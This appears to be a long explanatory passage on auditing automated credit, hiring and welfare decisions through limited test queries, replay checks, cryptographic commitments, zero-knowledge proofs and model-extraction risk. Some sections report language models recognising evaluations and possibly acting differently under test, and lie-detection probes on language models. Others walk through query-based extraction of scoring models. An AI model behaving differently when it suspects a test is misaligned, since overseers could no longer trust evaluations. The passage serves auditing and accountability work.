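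A rejected job applicant could query the employer's own system, with its actual prompt and cut-off, instead of a public model that may not resemble it. If the employer had kept the version it used to judge her, she would not have to guess which vendor supplied the software or whether it had changed since she applied.

An affected person could also start from her own file, whereas researchers have to invent people, who are sometimes implausible. Braun and colleagues warn that changing one fact at a time may have produced combinations that would seldom occur in the Rotterdam model's real cases, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Outsiders also cannot make up values for inputs they don't know exist. Few welfare recipients could have guessed that the model counted their emails to the city and their caseworkers' remarks on their appearance.

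Permission would also remove much of the legal risk, because testing within the owner's rules would break no terms of service.

The Italian insurers did not know which of the drivers asking for quotes were invented, so they could not easily have given the researchers better prices than everyone else. Outsiders would give up this advantage in return for a test interface, because its owner would know that every query was a test.

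## What can a limited number of queries prove?

Suppose an owner offers an honest test interface that runs the same model that made the decision. A refused applicant with 50 queries might want to know whether the model reacts to a particular fact in her file, and whether it treats people like her worse than others. Two queries can answer the first question, but the second can take hundreds or thousands.

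### One person's file

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The lender's scorecard in the earlier example is deterministic, so the borrower can test the disputed missed payment by running her file with and without it. If removing the entry changes the result from refusal to approval, that entry decided her case. She needs no statistics, because nothing else differed between the two runs. It would be sensible to repeat the first query to check that the answers do not vary by themselves.

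She can also find the income at which the decision changes. Suppose the lowest income the lender would accept is one of 32 figures, £1,000 apart. If a higher income never hurts her, she can test an income in the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. Five yes-or-no queries will find the figure.

These results hold only for her file. A change that lifts one applicant from just below the cut-off to above it may make no difference to an applicant who was already far above it. And a fact that had no effect when she changed it may still matter in combination with another that she did not test.

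### How many cases a claim about groups needs

Suppose a lender accepts 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, and an auditor wants to detect this from separate random samples of each. By convention, she chooses a test with 5 per cent significance, which would wrongly report a gap 5 per cent of the time if none existed. She also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real gap. The number of cases she needs in each group is roughly

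*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. Detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 50 per cent requires about 385 cases per group. Detecting one between 45 and 50 per cent requires about 1,560 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

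Most of those cases are needed to average out differences unrelated to sex, such as income and debts. A paired test removes these differences by running each file twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's. Pairs that get the same answer add no noise, so the auditor needs far fewer cases. In the formula, *d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² replaces the expression in square brackets, where *d* is the share of pairs that get two different answers.

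| Acceptance rates | Separate samples, cases per group | Pairs, if 20% get different answers | Pairs, if 10% get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 150 | 70 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,560 | 620 | 310 |

Each pair takes two queries, so even the easiest case in the table needs about 140 queries. Real gaps can be much smaller. In the CV study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within about 6 per cent of pairs and favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 1,040 pairs to detect that gap.

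One person's 50 queries make only 25 pairs. If she tested 25 randomly chosen files and no answer changed, the model could still change its answer in up to 11 per cent of all files, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

Refused applicants could pool their results, but they all start from a refusal, so changing a name can only help them or make no difference. Even if a model's answers changed for reasons unrelated to race, refused Black applicants would find that white names sometimes helped them. They would need to compare their results with those of refused white applicants who tried Black names, and that comparison would still leave out everyone the system accepted.

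Pairs and separate samples also measure different things, as the two figures for parents in Rotterdam showed. Only separate samples capture differences in income or work history between real women and men.

### What four or ten applications reveal about an employer

Economists face a harder version of this problem when they test human recruiters, because a recruiter may respond differently to the same application on different days. Researchers have usually accepted that a few applications cannot show whether one employer discriminates, and have reported averages across thousands of them. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, tried to draw conclusions about individual vacancies.

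Suppose a researcher sends an employer four applications for a job, two with white names and two with Black names, and the employer contacts only the two white applicants. If race played no part and the employer was going to contact two of the four, the chance that both would be white is one in six, so this result alone is weak evidence of discrimination. But researchers can use results from many other vacancies to estimate how common discrimination is and how often this pattern occurs. Using the 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Kline and Walters calculated that at least 73 per cent of vacancies with this pattern involved discrimination.

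The conclusion depends heavily on the statistical method. In a later experiment with recent graduates, one method suggested that at least 85 per cent of vacancies with the same pattern involved discrimination, while a fitted model gave an estimate of 62 per cent. The model's estimate rose to 80 per cent when the two white applicants also had the weaker CVs.

Kline and Walters estimated that a regulator sending ten applications to each vacancy could catch 7 to 10 per cent of discriminators while accusing fewer than 0.2 per cent of non-discriminators. Their model suggests that employers discriminate by race in 17 per cent of vacancies. Among 1,000 vacancies, the regulator would catch between 12 and 17 of the 170 discriminators and wrongly accuse at most one or two of the remaining 830. If it instead investigated every result that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, most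 of its accusations would be wrong. Non-discriminators are so common that even a small error rate produces many false accusations.

Judging a whole company takes far more applications. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), researchers sampled 125 vacancies at each large US employer in the study and tried to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy, for up to 1,000 applications per company. A test interface would make such work much cheaper, but 50 queries would still be far too few to judge a company.

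A refused applicant has neither 1,000 queries nor results from other employers. If the system's answers are noisy, she has to use some of her few queries to find out how noisy.

### When the same file gets different answers

Some models do not give the same answer every time. A language model that rates CVs may choose its words partly at random, so it can give the same CV different scores on different runs. In Stewart's scheme, one ground for appeal is a shift of more than 15 percentile points in a person's ranking, a threshold meant to be larger than this variation.

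Stewart's informal estimate of two to five points is for inputs with the same meaning, so it includes the effect of different wording as well as chance. Suppose that an unchanged file's scores vary independently from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points, because both scores vary. If a change to the file has no real effect, the scores before and after it will still differ by more than 15 points about 3.4 per cent of the time.

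This is a small risk for a single comparison, but someone who runs her original file once and spends the other 49 queries on variations makes 49 comparisons. On average, about 1.7 of them will pass the threshold by chance. These false alarms come in clusters because every comparison uses the same first run. If that run was unusually low, many changes with no real effect would seem to help. Roughly half of testers would see no false alarms, and the rest would see between three and four on average.

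Repeating each version and comparing the averages reduces the noise and makes a real effect easier to detect, but it uses up the available queries.

| Runs of each version | Variations in 50 queries | False alarms expected | Chance of catching a real 20-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1.7 | 76% |
| 2 | 24 | 0.06 | 84% |
| 5 | 9 | Almost none | 94% |

Running each version five times nearly eliminates false alarms but allows only nine variations. Running each twice may be better, since it allows 24 variations and still produces a false alarm for only a few testers in a hundred. Alternatively, she could try many variations once and then repeat only the suspicious ones, along with the original. She should judge the repeated variations by the new runs alone, because she picked them for their extreme first results.

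The repeats help less at Stewart's lower threshold of five points, which applies to people near the cut-off. The difference would exceed that threshold by chance 48 per cent of the time with one run of each version, and still 11 per cent of the time with five. Testing nine variations with five runs of each version would therefore produce about one false alarm on average.

All these figures depend on the assumed noise. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 5, false alarms at the 15-point threshold would almost disappear, even without repeated queries. The owner could measure the noise once and publish it so that testers wouldn't each have to measure it themselves. Stewart wants each answer to come with a confidence interval, which would give testers the same information if it described how much the result varies from run to run.

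Noise can also be a reason to complain. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an applicant whose true ranking is three points below the cut-off would pass about 27 per cent of the time. If she ran her unchanged file ten times and passed three times, she would have good evidence that chance helped decide her case. An owner who fixed the random choices in the test interface would hide this from her.

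### Does a tester need to see inside the model?

More queries make an estimate more precise, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need to study a model's internal calculations, training data and development records. Their central point is that a query can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions, because a model has too many possible inputs to try.

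Casper and colleagues add that black-box access hides which part of a system caused a result. For example, a tester who sees an answer cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter added afterwards. Explaining a decision by changing the inputs can also mislead, and gives an engineer little help in fixing the cause. To reduce the risk of leaks, the researchers suggest letting auditors run their tools on the owner's computers, or work at the owner's offices, without taking a copy of the model. This is a form of structured access, in which the owner keeps the model and sets conditions.

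Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. An answer to a query is unquestionably the system's own behaviour, whereas evidence from code or training data leaves what the finished system does open to dispute. The same test works on different models and after an update, and the owner doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. But they agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient because it cannot reveal, for instance, what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

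These positions are closer than the titles suggest, and the disagreement matters less for a refused borrower than for a safety auditor. The borrower can prove that removing one entry changes one result by comparing two answers, one with the entry and one without. The auditor wants to know whether any input could make a system behave dangerously, and a limited number of queries cannot establish that none would. The borrower faces the same limit if she wants to show that her lender's model never uses age.

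### Trading queries against access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each resource helps. They used small neural networks, which they call probes, as stand-ins for auditors. The researchers knew the right answers, trained each probe on some of them, and tested it on the rest.

The researchers varied the probe's level of access to the audited model, the number of queries it got, and its size, which served as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

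| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small yes-or-no models | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect answers that belong to a different input | 1,500 small yes-or-no models | 1 to 1,400 per model | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

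In the first task, the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups in the share that got a yes. The researchers trained the audited models to have gaps of many sizes. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Moving from answers alone to full access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

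This supports giving more queries to an auditor who studies groups before giving her access to the model's internals. But it doesn't mean 100 queries are enough in practice. The researchers trained the probes on 1,155 other models whose true gaps they knew, and an ordinary tester has no such collection. If she simply compared 50 answers from each group, with acceptance rates near 50 per cent, her estimate of the gap would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The audited models were also artificial and used only five facts about each person.

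In the second task, a dishonest developer might return the model's answer to a different input from the one the probe submitted. The researchers made this hard to detect by choosing a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

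Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. A false "no" looks the same as a true one, and telling them apart requires information about how that particular model behaves. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

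Stewart's interface would return scores, but the small increase from 0.50 to about 0.58 suggests that scores would reveal little manipulation. Even full access to the hidden layers raised the average to only about 0.69. Someone who suspects a rigged test therefore needs evidence other than the system's answers, such as a record of the original decision.

The third task used transcripts from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, some of which were instructed to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98.

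But when the researchers tested these probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had fit one kind of lie too closely. So an audit method that works well in one setting may fail in another.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the audit's purpose. Their results partly support both sides of the earlier debate, because bare answers were nearly sufficient for measuring a gap but useless for detecting a substituted answer.

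### Changing a field is not changing a life

Even with unlimited queries, a tester would have to decide what to change. Suppose a hiring model has no field for sex but subtracts 10 points for each year out of work. A woman who spent three years caring for a child scores 470, and the cut-off is 500. Changing her first name doesn't affect her score. Removing the three-year gap raises it to 500, and she passes.

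The career break is a proxy, or partial stand-in, for sex because women take more such breaks than men. Testing her name alone would not have revealed this. But the second result does not prove unlawful discrimination either. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) from disparate impact (using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without adequate justification). To show disparate impact, she would need evidence of how the rule affects women and men in general, and the employer could respond that career breaks predict job performance.

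Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a deeper objection to how researchers often treat race, as something they can give to one of two otherwise identical people, like a drug in a medical trial. Critics usually reply that nobody can change a person's race, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks this misses the problem, since an experimenter can easily change the name on an application.

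Kohler-Hausmann argues that race does not consist of such signs. If society created racial categories through slavery, segregation and unequal schooling, as most scholars in this debate accept, race also shapes what the other facts about a person mean. Two applicants who seem to differ only in race are then not identical in everything else. A degree from the same college, for example, may reflect different obstacles. She concludes that calling a decision discriminatory both describes and judges it, so a causal test cannot settle whether a decision is discriminatory without an account of what the category is and what fairness requires.

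*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) applies a similar criticism to diagrams that show sex as a separate cause of other facts about a person. If a university admits students by department, a tester who changes an applicant's sex but keeps her choice of department assumes that the choice is irrelevant to any unfairness. This assumption about how society works may be wrong.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends tests that change names. A rejected applicant usually wants to know whether the employer would have hired her if it had taken her for a member of another group, not what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as someone else, in which case she might never have applied. The employer infers race from the name, so changing the name can test whether the employer acts on that inference, even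 if race is more than a name.

This is a persuasive defence of a narrow test, although a name may signal other things, such as class. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, checked this concern with many different names and detailed public records, and defend using such names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) still object to equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Weinberger acknowledges that indirect proxies, such as a lender's use of neighbourhoods, are a harder case than names. Many scoring models receive no name, so proxies are often the only way race could affect their results.

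### People who could not exist

A tester might try to include proxies by changing a trait and everything that goes with it. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) uses a causal model to work out which other facts about a complainant would change if her sex or race did, then compares her with people who resemble the altered version of her.

This produces more believable people than changing one field, which can put a man's name on a file that lists maternity leave. The model may then respond to the odd combination rather than to the change, as with Maria's graduation year.

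The more facts the tester changes at once, the less she can say about any one of them. If she replaces the name, removes a period of leave and adds three years of experience, a better score may reflect only the extra experience. Changing related facts also depends on assumptions about what would have been different, which an employer can challenge. She could run two versions, one with only the name changed and one with the related facts changed too. If only the second alters the result, the related facts matter, and she can test them separately.

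### Evidence for an inquiry

The queries are still useful, provided that nobody treats their results as a verdict. Under Stewart's scheme, a suspicious result only obliges the organisation to explain itself. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is much weaker against this use, because the query only identifies a difference and a person makes the moral and legal judgment.

The strength of evidence required should depend on the consequences of the finding. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test that starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and places the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. The threshold for rejecting that presumption determines how often the test will wrongly flag a compliant system or miss one that breaks the law. If the only consequence is that an employer must explain a score, a few false alarms are tolerable. A fine or a finding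 of discrimination would require much stronger proof.

Kline and Walters found that a regulator that is unsure how employers behave, and wants to limit the worst possible outcome, should open more investigations than one that trusts a single statistical model. Its greatest risk is overlooking many employers that each discriminate a little.

Owners should not treat a clean result as proof that a system is fair, either. The employer whose model ignores first names could truthfully report that changing them never altered a score, but it would still have to justify taking 30 points from a woman who spent three years caring for a child.

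## How can a tester know that the tested system is the one that decided?

All these calculations assumed an honest test interface running the model that made the decision. A refused applicant cannot see whether that is true. Her test can miss the real decision in five ways, and the first four may be entirely innocent:

- The owner has updated the model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.
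- The interface lacks some of the data. A live system might fetch a fraud score from another company, while the test version leaves that field blank.
- The settings differ. A language model can rate the same CV differently under another prompt, and the same score can pass under one cut-off and fail under another.
- A person stepped in, such as a loan officer who overruled the score.
- The owner deliberately treats test queries differently from real applications.

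### When a system behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of deliberate special treatment for tests. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

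A more recent dispute concerns Meta's public database of ads on its platforms, which Japanese regulators searched to see how well the company was tackling scams. According to a Reuters report on internal documents, carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff regarded the searches as a test and worked to improve the results regulators would see. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson rejected this account and said the ad removals came from genuine action against fraud.

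An audited lender or employer could likewise answer test queries differently from real cases, and Godinot and colleagues show that changing a few answers can reverse an audit's conclusion. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) finds that to detect this, an auditor needs some idea beforehand of what the answers should look like. Goyal and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers alone reveal almost nothing about manipulation.

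A language model can behave differently under test even if its owner does nothing wrong. It may show signs of recognising the test, known as evaluation awareness, for instance by writing that someone is probably testing it, and may then act differently. Fortune (2025) reported such remarks from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated assessment. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

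These findings come from safety evaluations, and Claude most often identified a scenario as a possible test when it was unusual. An ordinary CV gives a model much less reason to do so. Still, a test interface should send an altered CV to the model inside the same prompt as a live application, with nothing to mark it as a test.

### Replaying the original application

Before testing any changes, an applicant should resubmit her original application. The lender's scorecard gave the borrower with the disputed missed payment 400 points. She submits her file exactly as the lender recorded it on the day of the decision. If the interface returns 400, it has reproduced the original score for this one input. If it returns 410, it may be using a newer file from which one of her three enquiries has disappeared. A score of 415 would be consistent with a file that shows a third year at her address. She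 should resolve any mismatch before relying on other results.

The tester needs to receive the recorded score with the refusal, before the lender knows she will run a test. CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract in Austria, got a score only after the refusal, and that score was inconsistent with the decision to refuse her.

A match on the original input does not show that the interface answers altered inputs as the deciding system would have. Suppose the lender has since reduced the points for a record without missed payments from 120 to 60 while keeping the cut-off at 500, and the interface runs the new scorecard by mistake.

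| Input | Version that decided | Version in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| File as recorded | 400, refused | 400, refused |
| Disputed missed payment removed | 520, approved | 460, refused |
| Five years at the address | 445, refused | 445, refused |
| No credit enquiries | 430, refused | 430, refused |

The replay matches because her own file gets no points for its payment record under either version. Two of her three altered files also get the right score. The third, which changes the disputed payment, gets the wrong score and would lead her to believe that correcting the entry could not have got her the loan.

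Replaying other people's applications could expose the mistake. If an earlier applicant had no missed payments, two years at her address and three enquiries, the lender's records would show 520 for her, while the interface would return 460. A regulator with access to many files could run this check. It should include approved applicants, because their files are more likely to resemble the altered ones.

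Replays are less exact when a language model's answers vary from run to run. Methods such as *DiFR* (2025) allow a closer comparison by rerunning the model with the same seed, a number that fixes its random choices. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such checks require the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), the full prompt and the seed. Customers of a closed commercial model don't have all of these, so an employer would need its supplier to keep them and run the replay.

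### Keeping the version and proving it is unchanged

A replay also requires the version of the system that made the decision. Under Stewart's scheme, there would be a presumption in the applicant's favour if the owner had discarded that version. An owner that kept a copy would still have to show that nobody had altered it.

A cryptographic commitment can show this. It is a short string that the owner calculates from a file and a secret random number. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write it as

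*c* = Com(*m*; *r*)

where *m* is the content and *r* the random number. The string *c* does not reveal the model, and the owner cannot later produce a different model that fits it. A lender could calculate *c* when it put a scorecard into service, lodge it with a regulator and print it on every refusal. If an applicant challenged a decision, the lender would show *m* and *r* to an inspector, who would recalculate *c* and compare.

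The commitment must cover everything that affects the result. Song's version for language models includes hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing each word. A lender should add its cut-off and the code that turns a credit file into inputs. It must also save the inputs, because the same scorecard will give a different result if the credit file has changed.

For a scorecard, all this takes very little computing or storage. An employer that rents a language model can commit to its own prompt, but only the supplier can commit to the model and keep the old version available.

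The commitment shows that the file is unchanged, but not that the lender used it. It would help if the lender logged the input, output, version, time and any change made by staff for each live decision and test query. The lender could lodge a commitment to each day's entries so that nobody could rewrite them unnoticed. An inspector could then replay both kinds of entries and count how often loan officers overruled the score. Since entries can be false when they are first recorded, the inspector should also compare a sample with the letters that applicants received.

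### Unannounced tests through the ordinary route

A tester can check the test interface's answers on altered inputs by submitting the same altered application through the ordinary application route and comparing the results. Researchers checked Volkswagen's cars in a similar way, by measuring their exhaust on the road as well as in the laboratory.

The borrower could run this test honestly by applying again once the credit agency had deleted the disputed payment. The interface scored her corrected file at 520, so the live system should give her 510 after deducting 10 points for the new enquiry, if nothing else has changed. A score of 450 would mean either that the lender had since updated its scorecard or that the interface had given her a wrong answer. A commitment printed on both results would help her tell which had happened.

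Auditors can make such comparisons on a larger scale. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who sends *n* queries through a declared test channel and already knows the right answers to *k* of them, for instance from the public service. If the firm has changed *m* of the *n* answers, the probability that the auditor catches it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

Here *q* is the probability that the firm cannot tell a check query from the others. If *q* is 0.8, the formula gives these chances of detection:

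| Share of answers changed | 5 check queries | 20 check queries | 50 check queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 98% |

A modest number of checks will therefore catch widespread changes but may miss rare ones. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that would force a dishonest firm to change many more answers. The firm first answers a large set of cases and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads only some of them, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides her choices from the firm, so the firm can't concentrate its changes on the cases she will read.

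In calculations using data on credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the probability of detection. In the hate-speech data, however, the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the cases, and detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check queries. Retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database of answers and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

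Outsiders cannot always test a system by submitting applications in the ordinary way. Banks verify identities, so an invented applicant may never reach the model. Volunteers can submit real applications, but they cannot freely change the facts in them.

### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

If the model is deterministic, a tester can compare two interfaces by giving both the same inputs. Language models require statistical tests, which researchers have developed mainly for customers who suspect that a supplier is charging for one model and running a cheaper one.

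In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the tester compares the interface's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, she typically collects one response from the interface and 100 from the copy. If the same model produced them all, the interface's response should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the copy's. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic, so the supplier cannot easily single them out.

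The test in *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only one response per prompt and no new reference responses for each audit. It measures how surprising each response would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences in how randomly the supplier lets the model choose words, and counts the responses that remain unusual. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 services that were running the claimed model.

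In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting that another model had written 10 per cent of the responses. But in one setting that imitated ordinary use, it never detected the substitute when that was the previous release of the same model. A tester would face much the same problem if an employer's test interface ran an outdated version.

Both tests require a copy of the claimed model, which rules out most closed commercial models. Model equality testing, an older method, needs only samples of text from the two interfaces. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this method did no better than chance when a supplier substituted 20 per cent of the responses. Harmless differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results.

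These methods are a poor fit for most refused applicants. They analyse generated text, while a hiring system may return only a score or a rejection. *API-TAIL* also treats an added default prompt as honest variation, although in hiring a changed prompt could affect the decision as much as a changed model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender could use one to prove that the scorecard behind commitment *c* gives the borrower's corrected file 520 points. The interface would return the score with a proof, and software on her own computer would check the proof against *c*, the file and the score. If her refusal came with a proof for the same *c*, she would know that the same scorecard had produced both results, without seeing its point values. Unlike a replay, this method works for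 altered inputs such as her corrected file.

*FairProof* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks, to show that a firm uses the same model for every prediction. *OATH* (2024) reduces the computation needed by letting the firm answer customers at close to normal speed and auditing a limited number of those answers later. It ran 1,343 times faster than earlier work on proving a neural network's fairness.

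The amount of computation a proof takes depends on the model and on what the firm has to prove. Melissaris and colleagues let a firm prove that it trained its model correctly on a particular dataset, and *FairZK* (2025) lets it prove that a model meets a measure of fairness. Song proves that individual responses came from a given language model, as does zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used for comparison.

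| Source of the figure | What the firm proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Melissaris and colleagues | Training of a credit-default model with 100 decision trees | 22 to 38 minutes, with 61 GB of network traffic |
| *FairZK* | Fairness of a model with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | One run of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using zkLLM | 388 seconds |
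| Song | One response from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds |

Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one, taking 2.4 seconds for zkLLM and about 10 milliseconds for Song's system. A scorecard performs only a few additions, so proving its result should take far less work than producing any of these proofs.

Proofs for language models are also getting faster. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and per token (a word or part of a word), partly because of better hardware. At that rate, proving a 32-billion-parameter model's reading of a 1,000-token CV would take about 15 to 25 seconds. However, *Sable* does not yet keep the model secret.

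With Song's default settings, the proof can also pass when just under half of the computation departs from the committed model. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns more generally of gaps between the assumptions behind such certificates and how firms use models in practice. Even a perfect proof would not show that the credit file was accurate or that a loan officer had followed the score.

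An applicant with 50 queries would need proofs only for the answers she relies on. The borrower's argument relies on two results, 400 for her original file and 520 for the corrected one. She could wait until she had every answer before choosing which ones the lender must prove, so the lender would not know in advance which ones it could safely get wrong. At the speed Song reports, two proofs would take 15 minutes of computing, and 50 would take more than six hours.

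## What would the queries reveal about the model and about other people?

A zero-knowledge proof hides a scorecard's point values, but someone may be able to work them out from the scores that come with the proof. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for rebuilding a model, exactly or approximately, from its answers to queries. Stewart's limit of 50 queries per decision is meant to prevent this. Whether 50 is low enough depends on how the model combines the facts and on what each answer contains.

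### Copying a score one fact at a time

Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 12 numerical facts:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂

The *x* values are the facts, the *w* values are their weights and *b* is the starting total. A tester has to find 13 unknown numbers, the 12 weights and *b*. She submits one file, then 12 copies of it, each with a different fact raised by one unit. The change in score for each copy equals the weight of the fact she raised, and she can then calculate *b* from the first score. After these 13 queries she can calculate the score of any file.

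A scorecard that gives points for levels instead of units takes a few more queries. If it has 12 criteria with four levels each, she needs one query for a starting file and three per criterion to test the other levels, or 37 in total. This assumes she knows where each level begins and ends. SCHUFA's public score also has 12 criteria, so this size is realistic.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of such attacks, calls this method equation-solving. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used it in an early demonstration of copying from commercial services, attacking models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, which sells machine learning as an online service. One target was logistic regression, which is common in credit scoring and converts a weighted sum into a probability. Anyone who sees the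 exact probability can reverse the conversion and solve for the weights as before. Exact copies of such models took 41 queries on average, according to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017).

If the interface returns only "accept" or "refuse", the tester has to search for the boundary. She takes one file that the lender refuses and one that it accepts, and keeps halving the gap between them. Ten halvings narrow the crossing point to 1/1,024 of the original distance. Twelve well-spread crossing points determine a flat boundary in 12 dimensions, so she can recover it to roughly one part in a thousand with about 120 queries. Halving the gap once more at each point doubles the precision and takes 12 more queries.

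Three refused applicants with 50 queries each could pool their queries to do this and have 30 left to find files that the lender accepts. They would learn whom the lender accepts, but not the scale it uses to score people.

So a limit of 50 queries per person does not stop people from copying a simple score. One person can copy it if the answers include exact scores. If they don't, three people together can copy the decision rule.

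### Models that do not simply add up

The 37 queries are enough because each level earns the same points whatever else is in the file. If each of the 4¹² (about 16.8 million) combinations of the 12 criteria could have its own result, a person could infer almost nothing about the rest from 50 answers.

Real models lie between these extremes. Rotterdam's fraud model combined 500 decision trees and 315 facts, and nobody could rebuild it exactly from 50 scores. Copying a model that recognises images can take far more queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attempt to copy an image classifier that started without any real pictures. The copy needed 20 million queries to classify 81 per cent of the test images correctly.

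Many people trying to copy a model would settle for an approximation. They can train their own model on the answers they collect and measure its fidelity, the share of new cases on which it agrees with the original. In one of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, 100 queries with explanations produced a close copy of a simple model trained on breast cancer data. However, measuring fidelity can make a copy seem better than it is. If a lender refuses 80 per cent of applicants, a copy that refuses everyone agrees with it 80 per cent of the time.

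### What the owner's own explanations reveal

A counterfactual explanation can reveal more than many plain answers. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such explanation can be enough to recover a linear decision rule exactly.

Suppose a lender counts income in units of £10,000, multiplies it by 3, adds 4 for each year in the applicant's job, and accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and one year in her job scores 10. The lender tells her that the nearest profile it would accept has an income of £68,000 and 7.4 years in the job. The changes are 4.8 units of income and 6.4 years, a ratio of 3 to 4, the same as the ratio of the weights. The ratios match because the shortest line from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and that direction depends only on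 the weights. The new values score 20.4 + 29.6 = 50, so they lie exactly on the boundary. She already knows from her refusal which side of it is rejected.

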